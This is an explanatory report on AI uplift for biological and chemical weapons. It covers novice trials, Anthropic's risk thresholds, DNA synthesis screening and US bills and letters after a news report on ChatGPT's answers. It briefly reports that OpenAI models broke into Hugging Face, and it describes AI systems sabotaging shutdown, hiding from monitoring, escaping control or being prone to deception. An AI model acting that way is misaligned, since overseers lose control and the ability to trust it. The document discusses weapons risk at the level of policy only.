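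Studies found no significant uplift in 2024 but large uplift ratios with 2025 models. That is worrying, but the studies used different tasks and some were very small. A ratio also doesn't show how well people did. Going from 5 to 20 per cent correct and going from 20 to 80 per cent are both fourfold improvements, but only the second would leave a novice with mostly correct answers.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares the computer study of 57 novices with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. It suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This fits the argument from tacit knowledge, but it is less reassuring if biologists come to do more of their work on computers.

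*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a later trial that used newer models but no laboratory. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, each relying entirely on either Kimi K3 or an unreleased version of Beam. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Everyone in the trial used a model, so there was no internet-only comparison group. At best, the design could show whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3. The sample was also small, with one major outlier, and the result was not statistically significant. If the plans were all poor, that would still be somewhat reassuring. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial by Hong and colleagues with 2026 models.

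### Users with scientific training

Most of these trials tested novices, partly because there are so many of them. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that this is the wrong measure, because uplift to experts matters more and will come first. An expert starts much closer to being able to make a weapon, so a little help could be enough. But few people have the necessary training, and very few of them are likely to want to kill anyone.

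The September review also suggested that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells. But nobody in their trial had much laboratory experience, so the trial could not test how a trained virologist would have done.

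Developers are also building agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three computer tasks that required both biology and programming, including writing code for robots that handle liquids. Every agent tested outperformed the median human expert on all three, although the agents were weaker where the task called for new reasoning instead of published methods.

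Such robots could weaken Palacios's argument, because a machine would supply some of the manual skill that an amateur lacks. The attacker would still need access to a suitable robot and the materials. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that agents can "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them try out far more designs. That is a different danger from the one in the Journal's report, and a trial with beginners would not detect it.

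### Anthropic's thresholds

AI developers have to decide how dangerous a new model is before anyone can run a long trial with it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, the lower, covers making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, a model would reach CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. OpenAI's High rating is closer to CB-1, since it concerns novices and known threats.

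In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between the lower and higher thresholds, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 24 July, the day before the Journal's report, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, repeats that judgement for a model available to the public. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. The company released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models.

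In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's safety document, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

The CB-1 judgement is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues. Their participants mostly used models more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and the trial could have missed a substantial effect even from those models. Anthropic also wrote that it "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, so the classification may be a precaution, as with OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.

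The CB-2 judgement is harder for outsiders to check. According to the outside review, Anthropic depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. These evaluations are slow, and the company released new Mythos models in June, September and November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the judgements before and after it may not use exactly the same standard. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in staying below a level that would require stricter safeguards, although its willingness to call the June decision unclear counts in its favour.

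### How an accurate answer can fail to help

The experts who called some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate" were judging written answers. Experts are good at finding false statements and recognising information that is hard to obtain elsewhere. But they may be poor judges of how useful an answer is to a beginner, because they can fill in a missing step without noticing the gap.

Knowledge tests have a similar limit. In one study that Ynetnews described, ChatGPT outperformed most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. Specialists wrote the questions in technical language, as Hong and colleagues noted of such tests generally. A beginner might not know what to ask, so high scores show what help a model could give someone who asks well. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing models' refusals, also notes the gap between these scores and real laboratory ability,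 and calls for more testing in physical laboratories.

A laboratory trial measures what people achieve with the model, so the results reflect their misunderstandings, clumsiness and failure to notice bad advice. It also includes a comparison group. But it takes months, tests only a few tasks and averages results across everyone in the group. If AI greatly helped two unusually capable people and nobody else, a trial of this size might well show no effect.

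ChatGPT could therefore have given a completely accurate protocol to a user who would have failed at the second step, or to one who might have succeeded with it but could also have found it in a textbook. In both cases the experts would be right about the answer, but the uplift would be close to zero. Their verdict also covers only the good advice, while the trial's results reflect the models' bad advice too.

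However, the trial does not show that the answers in the Journal's report were harmless. It tested techniques for making viruses, and OpenAI said that most of the queries were about poisons.

### Poisons

Most of the skills that participants in the trial lacked would be irrelevant to a poisoner, who does not have to keep an organism alive or make it spread from person to person. Some poisons are sold as ordinary products, and someone who wants to kill a relative needs only a small amount and already has access to the victim.

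Past cases, none of which involved a chatbot, suggest how large the difference can be. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories, but when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, nobody fell ill. It later killed people with the nerve agent sarin, including on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In the early 1990s, members of a small anti-government group in Minnesota made ricin from publicly available instructions. In 2018, German police stopped a man in Cologne who had also produced ricin.

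Some pathogens are easier to produce than some poisons. Sarin takes serious chemical expertise, while some bacteria are easy to grow. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, though none died. The argument from tacit knowledge is strongest for building a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence and much weaker for common bacteria and simple poisons.

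AI can also design new toxic substances. The MIT Technology Review article mentions an experiment in which a drug-discovery system, run in reverse, generated designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A chemist would still have had to make them. Someone planning to poison a relative would have little use for new poisons, because existing ones are deadly enough.

The ricin cases can support either side of the argument over uplift. If people could make ricin from printed instructions thirty years ago, a chatbot may add little information. But the same cases show that some amateurs can manage the remaining steps, so any extra help is more likely to lead to an attack. Unlike a printed recipe, a chatbot can adapt its explanation to the user, correct mistakes and answer further questions. Pearl wrote that the Journal described ChatGPT as giving instructions "patiently".

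It is unknown how much this adds. Neither the trial by Hong and colleagues nor the Los Alamos study had participants make a poison. Researchers could test it safely by replacing the poison with a harmless substance that takes similar skill to prepare, much as Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. Such a trial would probably take less time than theirs, and a larger share of participants might succeed, which would make any effect of AI easier to detect.

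## What lawmakers and regulators did

No lawmaker or regulator appears to have issued a letter, bill or statement in answer to the Journal's report. The main bills on AI and biological weapons were already before Congress, and most of the letters OpenAI received in the following weeks concerned the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had disclosed on 21 July, four days before the report, that its models were behind the break-in. Congress probably considered models that escaped their developer's control more urgent than a chatbot that gave some users dangerous answers.

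| Date | Action | Main concern | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | House subcommittee holds a hearing | AI and biosecurity | Before |
| 29 January 2026 | Senators introduce the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | Before |
| Early June | Heads of four AI developers write to Congress | Orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | Before |
| 24 June | Senator Jon Ossoff writes to the White House science office | Overdue federal screening rules | Before |
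| Late June | AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous abilities and incidents | Before |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control over AI | Before |
| 31 July to 10 August | Members of Congress and state attorneys general send letters | Mostly the Hugging Face break-in | After |
| 9 and 10 September | Three senators write to OpenAI | Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra | After |
| 9 and 15 September | OpenAI endorses state and federal bills | AI safety and biological threats | After |
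| October | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas | Consumer protection | After |

Congress had been looking at the subject for some time. At the December hearing, the chairman, John Joyce, said the government must keep assessing whether its "safeguards and reporting systems" were adequate, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

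### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence normally has to buy the genetic material or a machine that makes it, so a careful supplier can refuse the sale regardless of which chatbot the customer used.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA already do some screening voluntarily. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, want to make it compulsory through a U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules requiring suppliers to compare orders with a government list of dangerous sequences and verify that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose. A shared system would help suppliers notice when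 a customer has divided a suspicious order among several companies. The same rules would apply to firms that sell benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and anyone who receives federal money could buy only from suppliers that follow the rules. A court could order individuals who break the rules to pay up to $500,000 and companies to pay up to $750,000. To limit the burden on research, suppliers could offer a faster review to universities with a good record, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks.

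The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. More than four months later, the bill was still moving slowly through Congress, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in the Fortune article *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. Some companies that the bill would regulate support it, and the Office of Senator Cotton lists the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks as endorsers.

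In early June the heads of several AI developers added their support for compulsory screening in an open letter to Congress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. They warned of a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons from people who wanted them. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter.

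The signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records of what they sold and to whom, so that investigators could trace a dangerous order. The Cotton and Klobuchar bill does not explicitly require this, although the Commerce Department might need to require it for the audits. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that mandatory screening was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

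Senator Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, cited the open letter when he wrote to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 24 June. According to his letter (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026), a 2023 order by President Biden led to a federal screening framework in 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and that May he told Kratsios's office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Ossoff wrote, it was unclear whether a new version existed.

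Ossoff asked for its status and release date, and asked whether the government should regulate the use of AI in biology. He wanted answers by 17 July, eight days before the Journal's report. His office announced the inquiry on 10 July in a press release, *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and presented the inquiry as a response to the open letter.

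OpenAI said that most of the queries in the Journal's report concerned poisons. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would have done nothing about those, because someone who wants to poison a relative doesn't need to order DNA. Screening also cannot stop a person who gets a bacterium or virus from nature or from a laboratory's freezer. It is most useful against people trying to build a dangerous virus from its sequence. That is a small share of the danger the Journal described, but it includes the kind of attack that could kill the most people. Screening would also work when a chatbot's safeguards fail or the user switches to a model without any.

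### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill closest to the Journal's findings, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Accounts differ on whether it dates from May or June, but its text is dated 23 June. PYMNTS, a business news site that relayed Reuters' report, wrote that Moran introduced it on a Thursday, which was probably 25 June.

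Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The developers of those models would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one had occurred. The department would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

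The reportable events include attempts by a model to escape human control, theft of the files that contain a trained model, and abilities that could help hackers or speed up AI research. A developer would also have to report capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" work on chemical or biological weapons by people who would otherwise lack those capabilities. Moran's office said in a press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the United States had no clear and formal way of learning when something went wrong with an advanced AI system.

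#### Whether it would have covered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI would not have had to tell the Commerce Department about a user's dangerous question alone. If ChatGPT refused to answer, the model showed no dangerous ability and the safeguard worked. OpenAI could have banned hundreds of users for asking such questions without reporting any of them.

A detailed answer, by contrast, can reveal what the model can do. The bill's wording on weapons resembles OpenAI's own High level, so the company might have had to report GPT-5 as soon as it gave the model that rating. The bill requires only a reasonable belief that a capability "could" help, which would have weakened any objection from OpenAI that the rating was only a precaution. That objection would have become harder to sustain once employees thought a high-school student could follow some of the answers, at least if those answers concerned pathogens.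 The report would still have been about the model, with the user as part of the evidence.

The bill would also require developers to report near misses, meaning serious incidents that were reasonably likely to happen and that only luck prevented, for example because the user lacked the ability or intent to cause harm. Such near misses closely resemble the cases in the Journal's report, where some people got dangerous instructions but apparently attacked nobody.

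But the wording could let a developer argue that the clause does not apply. If a beginner failed to make a virus because he had no laboratory skill, the developer's lawyer could argue that an attack was never reasonably likely. The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which nearly all the novices failed, would support that argument. OpenAI could also say that its bans, and not only luck, had prevented the harm. That would be less convincing if the user already had the instructions. The clause would therefore apply most clearly to a trained biologist who got a useful answer and happened not to want to hurt anyone.

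The bill would probably not have covered the user who asked about ricin and spoke of killing their parents. Ricin can be a biological weapon, but the bill covers only uplift that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety, and most people would not put a poisoning within one family in that category. The Commerce Department could add other kinds of incident by regulation, but only ones related to serious harm to national security or public safety.

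Even a reportable conversation would have gone to the Commerce Department, not the police. The developer would have to include any known or suspected "threat actor" in its report, and the department could share that information with law enforcement. Seven days would be too long to wait for a report of a planned poisoning, but the department would have to require faster reports when a reportable event poses an imminent risk.

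The bill would ease the conflict of interest that Tim Marple saw in leaving companies to report their own users, by barring courts from admitting a developer's report as evidence against that developer and governments from using the information to regulate or punish it. A victim could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. But the public could not obtain the reports under freedom of information laws. Had the bill been in force, congressional leaders might have learned how many of OpenAI's users received detailed answers, but everyone else would probably still have had to rely on the Journal's sources.

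The bill is H.R. 9477. In August, its entry on the legislation-tracking site PolicyRisk, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, listed it as "introduced", the earliest stage.

### Shutdown powers and independent audits

Moran also introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, according to the official record of the bill. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would write rules within 90 days requiring these companies to be able to stop a system, cut off users' access to it or shut it down entirely.

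A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or escaping human control. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

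In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office linked the bill to the Hugging Face break-in and to the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The office attributed the shutdown to the models' hacking abilities. The Journal's report had mentioned the department's restrictions as an example of government control, but by the office's account they had nothing to do with biology. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so its sponsors had evidently been working on it before the disclosure.

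One supporter, Hamza Chaudhry, did mention biological weapons. He said in the press release, two days before the Journal's report came out, that AI would "soon provide meaningful assistance" in developing and using them. Coverage of the report also included his warnings.

The bill would have changed little for the users whom OpenAI banned. It would require a company to be able to suspend a person's account for breaking the law or the company's terms, which OpenAI could already do and did. Incidents that involve deaths count only if the system behaved in a way its developer did not intend and killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. None of the known cases comes near that. The bill's description of a loss of control concerns a system that pursues a goal of its own, which a chatbot tricked by a user into answering is hardly doing. A lawyer might still argue that a chatbot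 which gives forbidden instructions is acting against its developer's orders in a "high-stakes context", which is part of that description.

According to a 21 July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year and publish the redacted results. All frontier developers, those that make the most advanced models, would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a risk assessment with each new model. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the act would also replace a patchwork of state rules with a single national standard.

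This bill is the most likely to have clarified the dispute over GPT-5's rating. An auditor with access to internal records could have established whether OpenAI had lowered the rating and whether the model still had the required safeguards. The audits would be less likely to examine OpenAI's decisions about individual users.

Any of these federal bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

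California already has a reporting law, SB 53. According to the text on CounselStack, a legal research site, a developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a much shorter deadline than Congress is considering. But the law applies that term mainly to catastrophes, stolen models and models that developers lose control of. A user's threat to poison two parents would probably not qualify, even if it were imminent.

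### Letters and inquiries after the report

The first official letters to OpenAI after 25 July were about hacking. On 31 July Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, requested a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), does not mention biology. But Ogles and Ramirez noted a problem biologists would recognise, which is that users can overcome a model's safeguards, while the same safeguards can keep defenders from using the model for legitimate security work.

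On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in and to stop certain hacking tests (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also wrote that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. None of the eleven categories of documents they listed concerns biological weapons, poisons or banned users. But they demanded that OpenAI not punish employees for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. This could help insiders like those who spoke to the Journal, if they raised their concerns through the proper channels.

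The next day five Democratic senators criticised the Trump administration's "unpredictable oversight" of advanced models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked how the administration judges a model's national security risk. The White House has a framework for reviewing models before release, but companies take part voluntarily.

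Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass his bill by the end of the year because AI systems were already breaking into other companies, his office reported in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Nineteen House Democrats asked the Speaker on 10 August to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify. They too cited the hacking incidents, according to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026).

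Senator Bernie Sanders did raise biological weapons that day, in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Office of Senator Sanders, 2026). He wrote that AI had been used for the first time to create new viruses, and that this kind of work could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. He said the public had learned this that week. The Journal's report had come out more than two weeks earlier and was about what a chatbot had told its users, not what scientists had made with AI.

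Three more senators turned their attention to OpenAI in September. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) describes a letter of 9 September about the break-in, OpenAI's reported limits on an outside audit of it, and the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Blumenthal feared that Astra was harder to audit and more prone to deception. His office's account of the letter contains nothing about biology. He also promoted a bill he had introduced with Senator Josh Hawley in 2025 that would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deploying them.

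On 10 September Hawley opened his own investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. The Associated Press story *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) says both actions concerned the break-in and the safety of OpenAI's models, and does not mention biological weapons. It also notes that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and that even narrow attempts have failed.

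Congress came closest to the biological side of the subject that month when two Republican chairmen, Brian Babin and Rich McCormick, sent a set of letters. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, they asked the Department of Energy and two federal research agencies how they were promoting American biotechnology while guarding against biosecurity risks. Their questions concerned government-funded research, and the recipients have no power over ChatGPT.

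The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October). The inquiry had begun in the summer, but the timing does not show that the Journal's report prompted it. Because the FTC can act against deceptive practices, it could in principle examine whether OpenAI's public assurances about its biological safeguards were true. No member of Congress had asked for evidence on that point in a letter.

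### OpenAI's endorsements in September

OpenAI took its clearest position on legislation six weeks after the Journal's report. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do. He cited GPT-6 Astra's abilities, evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and a warning from the company's chief scientist, but did not mention the Journal's report.

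Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature and were headed to Governor Gavin Newsom. OpenAI's support came too late to affect the votes, but it could still have influenced the governor. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI's abilities.

One of the four, AB 1864, concerns biological threats. Lehane wrote that it would require DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesisers to follow federal screening standards. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* described it as a requirement for AI models, which would make it apply to OpenAI itself. Lehane's version is more plausible, because screening standards are written for DNA orders, not chatbots. The bill's reliance on federal standards could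 be a weakness, because the law can be only as strict as those standards, and in June Ossoff could not tell whether the White House had replaced the old ones.

On 15 September OpenAI backed three federal bills from both parties. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) names them as the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act. A company spokesperson said the bills would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses. EFE's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) added that they also cover defensive technology that AI could help create. Judging by their titles, two of the bills concern biological data, and none of the titles suggests rules for how chatbots answer dangerous questions.

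### Rules for DNA suppliers and rules for AI developers

The June open letter can be criticized because four AI developers warned that their own technology could help people obtain biological weapons, but asked Congress to regulate another industry. Compulsory screening would cost them almost nothing. AB 1864, which OpenAI supports, would also regulate another industry, as would the three federal bills, judging by their titles.

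The criticism has little bearing on whether screening is a good idea. DNA suppliers asked for the rules too, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which signed the letter. A supplier that already pays for careful screening has good reason to want its competitors to do the same. Screening would also protect against people who use freely downloadable models, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't control.

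OpenAI has also supported rules that would apply to itself. Lehane wrote that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks, and that democratically accountable standards should replace this. He listed state laws on AI developers that OpenAI had supported, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In September the company backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would make leading developers use independent assessors, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* also reported. That requirement could meaningfully constrain OpenAI, which currently rates its own models.

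OpenAI's support for such rules is less specific than its support for screening. The OpenAI endorsement that Reuters reported covered one provision of the FRONTIER Act, not the whole act. Lehane wrote only that OpenAI would "expect to support" frontier safety legislation in Congress that materially raised the standard, and he named neither of Moran's bills. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a single national standard, because it would not have to follow different rules in each state. Lehane nevertheless encouraged the states to keep legislating until Congress acts.

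This was a fair criticism of the June letter, but it is too broad for OpenAI's position by September. A narrower version is still strong, because the rules OpenAI described in most detail concern models that misbehave on their own, such as one that breaks into another organisation's systems. Lehane wrote that the company also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents and was still working out which ones a rule should cover. He did not say whether they should include a chatbot that gives a user instructions for a weapon, or a user who says whom they want to kill.
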